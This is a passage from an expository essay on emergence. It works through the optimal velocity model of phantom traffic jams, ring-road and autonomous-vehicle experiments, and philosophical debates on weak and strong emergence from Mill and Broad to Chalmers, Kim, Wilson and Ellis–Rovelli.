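Even flow is always possible in the model. If every gap equals b and every car travels at V(b), no driver has a reason to accelerate or brake, and the traffic can go round forever. The question is whether even flow returns after one driver accidentally speeds up or slows down.

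Take one driver in the line and let the car ahead of her drift slightly back and forth around the place it would have had in even flow. Call its displacement u and her own displacement y. Her gap is then b + u − y. For small displacements the speed she wants changes in proportion to the gap, by f × (u − y), where f is short for V'(b), the slope of V at that gap. (It is how much faster she wants to go for each extra metre of space.) Putting this into the rule gives

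acceleration of y = a f (u − y) − a × (rate of change of y)

This is also the equation for a weight on a spring, with friction, when somebody moves the other end of the spring by hand. Depending on the friction, the weight may swing less than the hand or more. If the car ahead swings regularly at a rate of ω radians per second, the follower ends up swinging at the same rate, and the size of her swing is that of the car ahead multiplied by

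G = a f / √((a f − ω²)² + a²ω²)

The disturbance grows from each car to the one behind if G is greater than 1. Squaring both sides, cancelling a²f² and dividing by ω² turns that condition into

ω² < a (2f − a)

Since ω² is always positive, no swing can satisfy this unless 2f is greater than a. So even flow breaks down when

V'(b) > a/2

Below this threshold every small disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line. Above it, slow swings grow. (On a loop the wave also has to fit a whole number of times into the line of cars, which raises the threshold a little, to about 0.51a with 22 cars.)

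The inequality describes something most drivers will recognise. When V'(b) is large, a slightly shorter gap makes the driver want to go much slower, and when a is small, she takes a long time to reach that lower speed. By the time she has slowed down enough, the gap has closed too far, so she has to drop below the speed of the car ahead to open it again. The driver behind her then faces a sharper slowdown than she did, even though every driver has followed the rule.

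*Universal behaviors in granular flows and traffic flows* describes the instability in terms of diffusion. Normally a bunch of cars spreads out, as a drop of ink does in water. Past the threshold, the diffusion constant is negative, so the bunch draws in more cars.

Bando and colleagues studied a case with a = 1 and V(h) = tanh(h − 2) + tanh 2, in units chosen for convenience. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1. They put 100 cars on a loop 200 units long, so the gap was 2, exactly where V is steepest, and the slope of 1 was twice the threshold of 0.5. If a car swings at 0.5 radians per unit of time, G is 1.11, and the swing is about eight times as large by the twentieth car behind. If the gap is 3 instead, the slope falls to 0.42, G falls to 0.80, and only a hundredth of the swing is left after twenty cars.

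With this V, the slope exceeds 0.5 for gaps between about 1.12 and 2.88. The loop therefore can't keep its even flow with 70 to 178 cars, but it can with fewer or more. Very dense traffic can stay even because everyone is crawling, so a small change in the gap hardly affects the speed a driver wants. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) reports that, for realistic versions of V, traffic also tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones.

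This calculation covers only the start of a jam, while the disturbances are still small. To see how the disturbances grew, Bando and colleagues ran a simulation in which they moved a single car forward by 0.1. By about the 700th step, the traffic had separated into four jams with open road between them. Cars in the jams had a gap of 0.323 and barely moved, at a speed of 0.032. The rest had a gap of 3.677 and travelled at 1.896, almost twice the speed of the original even flow. About half the cars were in jams at any moment. When the simulation started with a single jam of either 70 or 30 cars, the number in jams still settled at 50.

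### Why the jam travels backwards

Runestone Academy's online textbook chapter *Emergence and Free Will* lists the backward motion of traffic jams among the properties that wholes have but their parts lack. It is a good example because we can work out the backward motion by counting cars.

Suppose 1,800 cars an hour are approaching a standstill. They are travelling at 90 km/h, so there are 20 of them on each kilometre of road. In the standstill there are 140 per kilometre. During one minute, 30 cars reach the place where the tail of the queue was at the start of the minute. Meanwhile the tail has moved back and taken in the cars on that stretch as well. If it has moved 250 metres, that means another five cars, and 35 stationary cars fill exactly 250 metres. So the tail moves back by 250 metres a minute, or 15 km/h. The general formula is

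wave speed = change in flow / change in density = (0 − 1,800) / (140 − 20) = −15 km/h

where the minus sign means "against the traffic". No car has reversed. The jam moves because it gains cars at the back and loses them at the front, so that, like the wave in a football crowd, it is somewhere else a minute later.

The front's speed depends on how closely the cars stand and how soon each driver sets off after the one ahead. If one driver leaves every 1.7 seconds, the front also moves back at about 15 km/h and the jam keeps its length. A jam can therefore last for an hour although no driver stays in it for more than a few minutes. The two speeds also determine when the jam will disappear. If only 1,200 cars an hour arrive at 90 km/h, the tail moves back at 9.5 km/h while the front still moves back at 15 km/h, so a jam one kilometre long is gone in about eleven minutes.

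The formula also works for the simulated jams. For the gaps and speeds that Bando and colleagues found inside and outside their jams, it gives a backward wave speed of 0.15, about a twelfth of the forward speed of the cars on the open stretches.

### Cars on a circular track

Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, tested the model with real drivers. They marked out a flat circular road, 230 metres round, with no junctions or obstacles, and put 22 cars on it, evenly spaced and moving at about 30 km/h. They asked the drivers only to follow the car ahead safely and to try to keep up their speed. The researchers chose the number of cars by using a model to estimate the density at which even flow would become unstable.

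For a while the cars circulated smoothly. Then small differences in the gaps appeared and grew, until several cars had to stop. A photograph taken three minutes after the initial stage shows a jam of five cars. The jam moved backwards round the ring at roughly 20 km/h, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. A run with 23 cars produced a jam that moved at the same speed. Aerial photographs from 1967 of an American highway show a jam moving backwards at nearly that speed, although traffic on that road was far faster.

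In Kim's terms this was a theoretical prediction, derived from the components and how they interact. The physicists had produced jams without bottlenecks in simulations more than ten years earlier. The prediction was not entirely blind, because some of the group had helped stage a preliminary version of the experiment for a television programme in 2000. They also admit that 30 km/h seems fast for cars so close together, but say they needed that speed to make the flow unstable. The experiment shows that ordinary drivers can produce a jam without a bottleneck under the model's conditions, but not how often those conditions occur on a motorway.

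In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues then looked for the density at which jams begin. They laid out a circular track 314 metres in circumference on the baseball field inside the Nagoya Dome and had 52 students take turns driving identical small Toyotas. A laser scanner at the centre recorded every car's position about five times a second. Over two days they varied the number of cars from 10 to 40.

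Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. Between 28 and 30 cars, the researchers found both kinds of flow at the same density. Physicists call the even flow in this range *metastable* because it survives small disturbances for a while, but a larger one can end it. On a real Japanese expressway, jams begin at about 25 cars per kilometre, less than a third of the density on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues consider the figures consistent because free traffic on the expressway moves at 120 km/h instead of 40, and drivers going three times as fast need about three times the space. This rough comparison approximately accounts for the size of the difference.

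On the first day of the experiment, by contrast, the drivers were extremely cautious and didn't seem to drive at the requested speed. Variation in speed did not increase as cars were added, even with 35 on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues excluded that day's sessions from their main analysis, except for the warm-up runs. Excluding data after seeing the results deserves some suspicion, and it means the published threshold applies only to drivers who behave as they did on the second day. The ring and the cars were the same on both days and only the driving changed, so someone who knew the number of cars but not how the drivers reacted to each other would have predicted the wrong outcome for one of the days.

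### One car that damps the waves

If jams come from the way drivers react, changing how a few of them react should prevent jams. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) built a similar ring in Arizona for *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. It was 260 metres round and held 21 or 22 cars. A computer could take over control of one car's speed while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that they wouldn't smooth out the stop-and-go waves themselves.

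In each of three experiments, the team waited for a wave to form and then changed how the special car drove. It held close to the average speed of the traffic instead of rushing up to the car ahead and braking, so a gap opened in front of it when the car ahead sped off and closed when that car slowed.

| How the special car was driven | Wave first seen after | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
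|---|---|---|---|---|
| By computer, at a speed set by the researchers | 79 s | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| By a trained human, at a speed given by an observer | 55 s | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| By computer, which estimated the average speed itself | 161 s | −55% | −28% | −2.5% |

These percentages compare the traffic when waves first appeared with the best period of control in each experiment, so they show the control at its best. The chosen speed also mattered. In the computer-controlled run with a set speed, the waves almost vanished at 7.5 metres per second, came back when the researchers raised the setting to 8, and faded when they lowered it again. The waves returned when the researchers switched the control off. This sequence is hard to explain unless the single car was responsible.

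The optimal velocity model helps to explain why one car was enough. A disturbance on a ring passes through every car before returning to its starting point, so its total growth is the product of all the G values. If twenty drivers each enlarge a swing by 11 per cent, it returns about eight times as large. One car that passes on less than an eighth of the swing cancels the growth caused by the other twenty.

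On a motorway, new cars keep arriving and people can change lanes. In 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES sent 100 partly automated cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), this was the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway at the time. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in one part of the experiment, a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. This is encouraging, but an open road allows a weaker test than a ring. In Arizona the same cars came round again after the researchers switched off the control. On the interstate, the drivers before and after were different people, who might have driven more or less smoothly anyway.

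Cameras along the same road have since given researchers far more data. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses 276 of them, covering every lane for 4.2 miles, to generate more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories through stop-and-go traffic. It estimates how much pollution could be prevented by smoothing traffic on such a road. This estimate is not a result of the 100-car test.

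### What the model predicts and what it needs to be told

The model can predict when a road is crowded enough to jam, but not which driver will set the jam off. In Arizona, the first wave appeared after 55, 79 or 161 seconds with much the same people on the same ring. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009), another account of the 2008 experiment, reports a wait of roughly ten minutes.

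The timing of a jam is hard to predict because it depends on the starting conditions. Perfectly even flow would last forever in the model, so a jam has to grow from some small irregularity, and a smaller irregularity takes longer to become a jam. In the case that Bando and colleagues worked through, the fastest-growing disturbances take about 30 units of time to become ten times larger. Making the first irregularity ten times smaller therefore delays the jam by about 30 units, whatever the original size, so even a poor guess about that size gives a usable range for the timing. But real drivers add new irregularities all the time, and a jam may have grown from dozens of them, so there may be no single driver who started it.

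None of this suggests strong emergence, because someone who knew each car's wobbles and each driver's reactions could follow the growth of the jam step by step. People can't get all that information, but they may still be able to see a jam coming, because disturbances take longer to die away as traffic approaches the threshold. *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic* (2024) studies this slower recovery as a way to anticipate congestion.

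Predictions about traffic need inputs from several places:

| Prediction | What we need to know | Where we get it |
|---|---|---|
| The density at which even flow breaks down | V(h) and a | Measurements of drivers' gaps, speeds and accelerations |
| The speed at which a jam moves back | Spacing in the jam and the delay before each driver sets off | Measurements of drivers, or recordings of earlier jams |
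| The time of day when the road fills up | How many cars arrive each hour | Working hours, holidays and the map of the city |
| The driver and the second at which a jam starts | Every small variation in speed | Out of reach in practice |

Researchers have to measure V(h) and a, since nobody has derived them from psychology, let alone from brain cells, and the prediction is only as good as the measurement. Stern and colleagues, for example, tuned their controllers in simulations with a model of human driving fitted to data, and in road tests with one car following another. In their experiment, waves appeared at 0.081 to 0.085 cars per metre, close to the density at which 25 Toyotas had circulated freely in Nagoya. American cars are longer, which leaves less space between them at the same density, and the Arizona drivers were told to close gaps. Both differences could lower the critical density,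 so a figure measured in one country may not apply in another.

Small changes to the rule can also matter. In *Generalized Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow*, a driver also responds to the gap in front of the car ahead. If that gap has a weight p of no more than a half, uniform flow breaks down only when V'(b) exceeds (a/2)(1 + 2p). With a weight of a quarter, the threshold is 50 per cent higher than for a driver who watches only the car ahead. A model fitted to drivers who watch only the car ahead would therefore predict jams where drivers who look further ahead have none.

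The time of rush hour depends on things outside the road, such as working hours. If offices close at five and send 2,000 cars an hour towards a stretch that can carry 1,800, 200 cars an hour have to wait, and the density rises until the road jams. The optimal velocity model explains what happens next, but it has no term for office hours. The researchers who studied Interstate 24 left out holidays because traffic was light, although the road was the same. Given the calendar and working hours, the daily pattern is one of the easier things to predict about traffic.

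### Do real motorways have two kinds of traffic or three?

Some traffic engineers doubt that phantom jams are common outside experiments. They think that every jam on a real road begins at a bottleneck, and that a jam seems to have no cause only when nobody has looked far enough for one. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that a bottleneck triggers a jam by pushing the traffic density above the critical value. The two views are closer than they sound. A slip road causes the jam in the interventionist's sense, since closing it would prevent the jam, but it does so through the instability that the ring experiments showed. Engineers who want to predict where jams will form should look at bottlenecks first.

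The physicist Boris Kerner has a more far-reaching objection, which is that the optimal velocity model has only two kinds of traffic, free flow and jams, while he concluded from motorway measurements that there are three. The third is *synchronized flow*, dense traffic that keeps moving at similar speeds in every lane. It usually begins at a bottleneck and stays there, whereas the jams, which he calls *wide moving jams*, travel backwards through junctions and bottlenecks without losing their shape. In his account, free flow on a real motorway first breaks down into synchronized flow, and moving jams may then form inside that rather than directly from free flow.

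Kerner disputes the optimal velocity model's central assumption that each gap has one right speed. He thinks drivers in synchronized flow accept a range of gaps at the same speed, as long as they are neither uncomfortably close to the car ahead nor far enough behind it to want to catch up. If so, no single curve V(h) describes them, and the slope V'(b) that the stability condition depends on isn't well defined.

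His critics accept that measurements of dense traffic are scattered, but think simpler models can account for this. The scatter could arise because lorries and cars keep different distances, and because roadside detectors average over traffic that is still changing. In *Stability Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic and Granular Flow*, the ordinary optimal velocity model on an open road, where cars enter at one end and leave at the other, settles into an oscillating flow that shares some features with synchronized traffic. Yang and Monterola (2014) built a simple model from the measured relation between flow and density, and found that it reproduced many features of motorway traffic near a slip road. They argue that randomness, different types of vehicle and complicated driving behaviour are not fundamental to much of what we observe. The model's match with the flow–density plot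 is only weak evidence for this, because they built the model from that plot, so the other features it reproduced are better evidence.

The Nagoya experiment also showed that detectors can miss a jam. In two sessions the cars in the jam came to a complete or almost complete stop, yet a plot of flow against density looked much like free traffic, because the measurement counted only passing cars and so missed the stationary ones. The positions of the cars over time showed an ordinary jam. Tadaki and colleagues concluded that stop-and-go traffic is not a separate phase from slower-moving jams. They are probably right, but this doesn't refute Kerner. His extra phase is a different kind of flow that typically appears at a bottleneck, and their ring was designed not to have one.

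Replies of this kind show that two-phase models can reproduce some of what Kerner describes, but not that drivers have one preferred gap for each speed. Both sides derive traffic from what drivers do, so their dispute is about which interaction rule is correct and doesn't support strong emergence. The best way to settle it would be to watch the same drivers for a long time in dense traffic and see whether each returns to one gap at a given speed or drifts between several. Even the cameras on Interstate 24 can't easily do this, because they cover only 4.2 miles, which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour passes in less than nine minutes.

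## What separates weak from strong emergence, and is there any strong emergence?

The wheel and the traffic jam are both weakly emergent, since physicists can derive them from their components, arrangement and interaction rules. People who believe in strong emergence have usually relied on other examples, such as chemical compounds, living bodies and conscious experience. Whether any of these qualifies depends partly on how much we allow the predictor to know, and philosophers disagree about that.

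### Mill on effects that add up

The philosopher John Stuart Mill drew an early version of the distinction in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He asked when we can work out what several causes will do together from what each does alone. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Opposing causes can combine in the same way. A stream that fills a reservoir and a drain that empties it may leave the water level unchanged, but each still moves as much water as it would alone.

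Mill thought that when ingredients combine chemically, the laws they followed separately stop holding and new ones, which he called *heteropathic* laws, replace them. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid. He thought the same was true of living bodies, and that however much we learned about gelatine and fibrin, we could never predict that a tongue made of them could taste.

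Mill considered these breaks exceptions. The weight of anything, including an animal, is the sum of the weights of its parts, and heteropathic laws can themselves combine in the ordinary way. He therefore hoped that the complicated facts about living things would follow from a few simple laws of life, even though those laws would never follow from the laws of the ingredients.

Mill, like Morgan after him, ties predicting a whole too closely to adding up its parts. The jam on a ring of 22 cars isn't the sum of 22 solitary drives. But in the optimal velocity model, every driver follows the same rule whether she is alone or in the jam, and only the sameness of that rule matters for deriving the jam.

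### Broad's definition

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asked about deduction instead of addition. Suppose that a whole consists of components A, B and C in an arrangement R. On his definition, a characteristic property of this whole is emergent if three things are true:

- Every whole with the same kinds of component in the same kind of arrangement has the property.
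- A, B and C can also occur in wholes with other arrangements.
- Nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in those other wholes.

A *mechanist*, in Broad's terms, denies the third point. Both sides accept the first, so emergence in this sense allows the parts to determine the whole completely. Broad said that silver and chlorine determine the properties of silver chloride, because the same elements in the same proportions and relations always produce a substance with those properties. Sperry argued from this kind of repeatability that emergent properties are predictable in principle, but for Broad it left open whether anyone could deduce them.

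Without the phrase about other wholes, nearly everything would be emergent. Broad gives the example of two taps. Even if we know how much water each one delivers per minute by itself, we can't deduce that both together will deliver the sum. They may share a pipe, so that each runs more slowly when the other is open, or one may be hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes. To predict any whole, even a mechanical one, we need to know how its parts behave separately and the *law of composition* by which those behaviours combine. We can learn such a law only by studying some wholes.

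In mechanics, the law we learn from some wholes also applies to others that nobody has examined. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave if she knows how it is put together and has studied springs and rigid bodies elsewhere. Broad believed that chemistry had no law of this kind. Chemists had to study silver chloride itself to learn its properties, because no known rule let them derive those properties from silver, chlorine or other compounds of either element. He called the law that connects silver chloride with its elements "unique and ultimate", but only "so far as we know", and he didn't claim to have proved that chemistry was emergent.

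If there are such laws, the sciences form a hierarchy. Broad called a law that links one level, or "order", to the next a *trans-ordinal law*, and a law that holds among things of the same order an *intra-ordinal law*. He saw nothing unscientific about a trans-ordinal law, which people can use to make predictions like any other. Its one peculiarity is that nobody can discover it before meeting an example of the higher-level thing. He then divided the properties of a complex thing into three classes, which also apply to the wheel and the jam:

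| Broad's class | His example from living bodies | In the wheel and the jam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinally neutral: lower orders have the property too | Mass | The weight of the wheel or the cars |
| Reducible: only this order has it, but we could in theory deduce it | Much of the beating of the heart | Rolling; a jam moving backwards |
| Ultimate: only this order has it, and nobody could deduce it | Perhaps reproduction | None known |

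A wheel's rolling, like a clock's behaviour, is reducible because we can predict it from what we learn about other objects. We can learn about gravity from falling stones and about the bonds in steel from testing a metal bar, then combine the forces by a rule that holds for every solid object. We need to observe a wheel only to check the prediction.

The jam is harder to classify. A researcher who had only watched people drive alone couldn't derive a jam, because she wouldn't know how drivers react to a shrinking gap. But Broad allows her to study the components in wholes other than the crowded ring, such as one car following another on a test road. Measurements of such pairs can supply everything the optimal velocity model needs.

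The derivation would fail if drivers began to react differently as soon as a twenty-second car joined the ring, and nothing they could see, hear or remember explained the change. Researchers would then have to study whole rings to find out what happens on them, and the jam would be emergent in Broad's sense. The cautious drivers in Nagoya were different, because a test with two cars could presumably have revealed how they reacted.

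### Did quantum mechanics refute Broad?

Broad's best examples came from chemistry, and physicists soon gave an account of chemical bonds. In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to hydrogen, the simplest molecule, which has two nuclei and two electrons. They explained its bond by showing that the energy is lowest when the nuclei are a certain distance apart and share electrons of opposite spin. The first estimate of the bond's strength was about a third too low, but better approximations later closed the gap. The calculation used the charges and masses of the particles and an equation that also works for single atoms, so it seemed to supply the general law of composition that Broad thought chemistry lacked.

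In his 1992 history of British Emergentism, the movement from Mill to Broad, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that scientific advances, "not philosophical criticism", brought it down (quoted in Hilbert and Sartenaer, *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*). According to McLaughlin, the emergentists believed in forces that appear only when matter has a particular configuration. He held that this belief contained no philosophical mistake and could have been true, but that science gave people good reason to think it false.

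Hilbert and Sartenaer reject this history. They point out that philosophers attacked emergentism throughout the 1920s and 1930s, often calling it incoherent. In 1926, for example, Stephen Pepper argued that an emergent property must either be nothing more than its physical basis or be so independent of it that the view turns into dualism. His argument anticipates Kim's exclusion argument. Hilbert and Sartenaer also found no text from the period that presented quantum mechanics as a serious problem for emergentism. Several authors cited quantum mechanics in support of emergentism, and Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that biology had to take the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody could explain.

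This evidence makes McLaughlin's account of why philosophers lost interest look doubtful. It doesn't make Broad's examples any stronger, because whether we can derive a bond from electrons and nuclei doesn't depend on what Bohr thought about life. Hilbert and Sartenaer don't contest McLaughlin's separate claim that emergentism is false. They do endorse one early objection that seems unfair to Broad, that he never explained why we could know the laws of motion without experience but not the laws of chemistry. Broad didn't claim that we could know the laws of motion this way, and he meant his example of the taps to show that even in mechanics we have to learn from experience how causes combine.

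Chemistry poses a more serious challenge to the quantum account. Seifert (2022), in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*, reports that philosophers mainly defend strong emergence there, especially for *molecular structure*, which is how a molecule's atoms are bonded and placed. In one of Broad's own examples, acetone and propionaldehyde behave differently, although a molecule of either contains three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, explains that compounds like these have the same *Hamiltonian*, the expression for energy from which a quantum calculation starts. A calculation that begins with nothing else gives the same results for both. In practice, chemists choose positions for the nuclei, hold them fixed and calculate what the electrons do around them.

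The philosopher Robin Hendry concludes that molecular structure is strongly emergent and influences the particles that make up the molecule. Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, raises several objections, including that Hendry's evidence would count equally against supervenience, which he accepts. If acetone and propionaldehyde did not differ at all in their quantum-mechanical particles, the whole could differ without any difference among its parts, which supervenience rules out. If the particles do differ, for instance in where the nuclei are likely to be, a derivation can start from that difference.

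The second option seems right. As with Sperry's building, a predictor is allowed to know the arrangement, so the calculation can include it. Physicists still have to explain why nuclei in ordinary molecules have fairly definite positions, when the most general quantum description doesn't give them any. But this problem is part of a wider puzzle about how quantum mechanics gives rise to the everyday world, and isn't specific to chemistry.

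### Emergent relative to a theory

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that it makes no sense to call a property emergent without saying what we are trying to derive it from. We have to specify what counts as a part, which facts about the parts we may use, and which theory we may apply to them. A property is emergent relative to these choices if nobody can deduce it from them, so it may stop being emergent when we have a better theory.

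The choice of facts matters because an unrestricted list makes the question trivial. If the properties of hydrogen include "forms a clear liquid when it burns in oxygen", then we can deduce from them that water is a clear liquid. Broad had noticed the same problem. He wrote that we could say either that silver has hidden properties that only chlorine brings out or that we don't know the law for how the two elements combine, and that the choice makes no practical difference.

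On this account, the hydrogen bond in water and the bond in the hydrogen molecule mainly illustrate the history of physics. Chemical bonds were emergent relative to the theories of 1900, but many were no longer emergent relative to those of 1930, even though the molecules hadn't changed. Hempel and Oppenheim took this to mean that emergence reflects the extent of our knowledge and isn't a feature of the world.

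Hempel and Oppenheim were right about what people are entitled to claim at any given time, but Broad was asking a different question. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. In their terms, his question is whether a property is emergent relative to every true theory of the parts that people could learn without studying the whole. That question has an answer whatever the state of science, even if nobody knows it. Their argument does show that we can't answer it just by finding that a property is emergent relative to our current theories.

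*The Material Mind*, by Max Kistler, adds that the choice of which laws to allow can settle in advance whether a property is deducible from its parts. If a property depends only on the parts and their organisation, there is presumably a law connecting them, and anyone who knows that law can deduce the property. So even Broad's emergent properties would be deducible if trans-ordinal laws were allowed. Broad and the mechanists disagree about whether such a law is basic or follows from more general laws.

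### Chalmers's case for consciousness

If chemistry were mechanistic, Broad's archangel could work out from the structure of atoms alone that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia and that ammonia dissolves easily in water. But Broad thought the archangel could not work out what ammonia smells like. The archangel could follow its effects through the lining of the nose and along the olfactory nerve, but he could not know that a smell accompanied them unless someone told him or he had smelled ammonia himself.

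David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, put this kind of case at the centre of the modern debate in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about that domain. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the low-level principles. (He includes surprise, whereas the definition of weak emergence used so far only requires that the property follows. Mark Bedau uses the term more narrowly, for wholes that people can predict only by simulating them.) Chalmers thinks that there is one clear case of strong emergence, and that it is consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

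1. A scientist might know every physical fact about colour vision without ever having seen red. She would not know what seeing red is like.
2. We can describe, without contradicting ourselves, a world that is physically identical to ours but in which nobody is conscious.
3. If truths about experience followed from physical truths, the scientist could work out what red looks like, and the description of that world would contain a hidden contradiction.
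4. So truths about experience don't follow from physical truths.
5. In our world, however, experience depends on the brain, and the same physical state always brings the same experience.
6. There must therefore be further basic laws that link physical states with experiences.

These further laws closely resemble Broad's trans-ordinal laws, and the argument is probably the best there is for strong emergence. Physicalists, who believe that consciousness is entirely physical, have attacked several parts of it.

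Some of them reject the first step, or the use Chalmers makes of it. David Lewis argued that when the scientist finally sees red, she gains an ability rather than learning a fact. She can now recognise red and picture it, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle can do something new without learning a new fact about bicycles. This seems only partly right, because she could also wonder whether other people's experience of red is like hers, which looks like a question about a fact.

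Others deny that anything is left over to deduce. According to *illusionism*, brains represent themselves as having indescribable inner qualities, and science needs to explain only why people are so convinced that they have them. The advantage of this view is that brain scientists could hope to explain a conviction. The obvious difficulty is that pain seems to hurt whether or not we have a theory about it.

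A more popular reply accepts that nobody could make the deduction but denies that this shows anything non-physical exists. People knew about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O, and they could not have found out by thinking about the word "water". Similarly, an experience may be a brain state that we know in two ways, by having it and by studying it. We would then find it easy to imagine one without the other, even though they are the same thing.

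Chalmers answers that the comparison with water fails. Someone who knows that "water" refers to the clear liquid in rivers and lakes, and knows what all the molecules are doing, can work out that water is H₂O. No comparable reasoning seems to take us from facts about neurons to the experience of smelling ammonia. Kistler, by contrast, thinks the laws linking brains with minds are no more mysterious in principle than those linking atoms with molecules, and seem so only because we are much further from discovering them.

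The comparison with water also raises a problem for physicalists. If experiences are brain states but not even a perfect reasoner could deduce this from the physical facts, then consciousness is strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition, even though it consists only of brain states. A physicalist who holds this view has to reject failure of deduction as the test for strong emergence and ask instead whether there are extra laws or properties. This reply is reasonable, but it shows that the standard definition combines a claim about what a reasoner could work out with a claim about what exists.

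### Kim's functional reduction

The comparison with water raises the question of what makes it possible to deduce a property of the whole from its parts. Kim's answer is a three-step procedure he calls functional reduction. The first step is to define the property by its typical causes and effects. The second is to find the lower-level thing that plays this causal role, and the third is to explain how it does so.

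A gene, for example, is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this, and they have a theory of how it stores and transmits the information. No question remains about why DNA is accompanied by genes, because being a gene just means passing on characteristics in this way.

Traffic jams are easy to reduce in the same way. We can define a jam as slow, dense traffic that cars enter at the back and leave at the front, and the optimal velocity model explains how drivers produce it.

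Kim preferred this procedure to an older one, associated with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which derives the laws of the higher level using "bridge laws" that connect the two levels, such as "whenever such-and-such nerve fibres fire, there is pain". Kim objected that these are exactly the laws an emergentist wants explained. Assuming them does not explain why pain rather than an itch accompanies the firing of those fibres, or why any feeling does.

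Kim's procedure works only if the first step captures everything about the property. He thought it would work for perception, reasoning and the use of information to guide behaviour, and noted that engineers had arguably already built machines with such abilities. He doubted it would work for the way experiences feel. If we define pain as the state that injury causes and that makes people pull away, neuroscientists can look for the state that does this, but the definition seems to leave out the fact that pain hurts. He concluded that the emergentists had been wrong about chemistry and biology, understandably given the science of their time, and were probably right about conscious experience. Chalmers made the same exception, but Kim was less enthusiastic about it because his exclusion argument implies that a property that resists reduction has no effects.

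### Wilson on the powers of wholes

The philosopher Jessica Wilson argues, most fully in *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), that weakly emergent properties can do something of their own even if they follow from the parts. Her account relies on *powers*, which are what a thing can bring about in suitable circumstances. On her account, a higher-level property that depends on a lower-level one is weakly emergent if it has some but not all of that property's powers, and strongly emergent if it has at least one power that the lower-level property lacks.

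The exact arrangement of atoms in a brass door key, for example, has the power to open a particular lock, carry an electric current and tarnish in a particular pattern. The key's shape can open the lock, but the other powers depend on the metal. A steel copy would open the same lock and tarnish differently. The shape is therefore a different property from the arrangement of atoms because it has fewer powers, although it has no power that the arrangement lacks.

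In his exclusion argument, Kim worried that the lower-level cause would leave nothing for the higher-level cause to contribute. Wilson answers that a key's shape and its atoms don't compete to turn the lock, because the single power that turns it belongs to both.

Critics object that a property hardly has powers of its own if they all come from the object's parts. They are right if "its own" means additional, and Wilson doesn't claim that weak emergence adds powers. The key's shape has a particular selection of the parts' powers, which is enough to make the shape useful to talk about and a real cause of the door's opening. This would not have satisfied Sperry, who wanted the whole to contribute something that its arranged parts did not.

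### Ellis and Rovelli on what brains do

The cosmologist George Ellis believes that higher levels in biology contribute something extra. His *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) includes an edited exchange with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who thinks that physics at the smallest scale determines what a brain will do, or at least how likely each outcome is.

They agree that the basic laws never change with the context, that nobody could use those laws to calculate what a brain will do, and that scientists need higher-level ideas to understand it. Rovelli also accepts that smoking causes cancer and that excitement moves the electrons in a person's body. But he says "smoking" is a name for a very large collection of possible arrangements of particles, most or many of which develop into arrangements that we call "a person with cancer".

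He gives the example of Jupiter slightly raising a drop of seawater on a beach in Marseille. We can't calculate this from every grain of matter in the solar system, so we talk about planets instead, but the planet is nothing more than its grains.

Ellis answered that the higher level sets the context in which the particles act. Rovelli replied with an example of two planets where people play chess, but can castle after moving the king on only one of them. The difference in the rules affects what happens, but it can't exist without a physical difference. The context is already part of the physics, because players who follow different rules have different memories, so their synapses, the connections between their brain cells, must differ too.

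Rovelli's example establishes supervenience, which leaves open whether anyone could derive the game from the particles. He thinks the game is derivable in principle because nobody has ever found physics failing in conditions where it ought to hold. He argues that cases too complicated to calculate are not evidence against this view.

In his published response, Ellis concedes the point for short periods, during which the structure of the brain stays the same. Over longer periods he thinks Rovelli is wrong, because learning strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others, and the changed connections constrain the particles differently. He adds that the brain is an open system that keeps receiving new information, so its state in the morning can't determine what it will do in the afternoon.

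The argument about learning is not convincing. Ellis accepts that once the constraints are settled, physics alone determines the next step. But the constraints are arrangements of particles, produced by earlier steps. If we divide an hour of learning into very short periods, physics accounts for each of them, including the small changes in the connections, and therefore for the whole hour.

Ellis is right that a brain by itself doesn't determine its future, but neither does a motorway, because new cars keep arriving. Rovelli had already said that the relevant particles "of course" include those outside the person.

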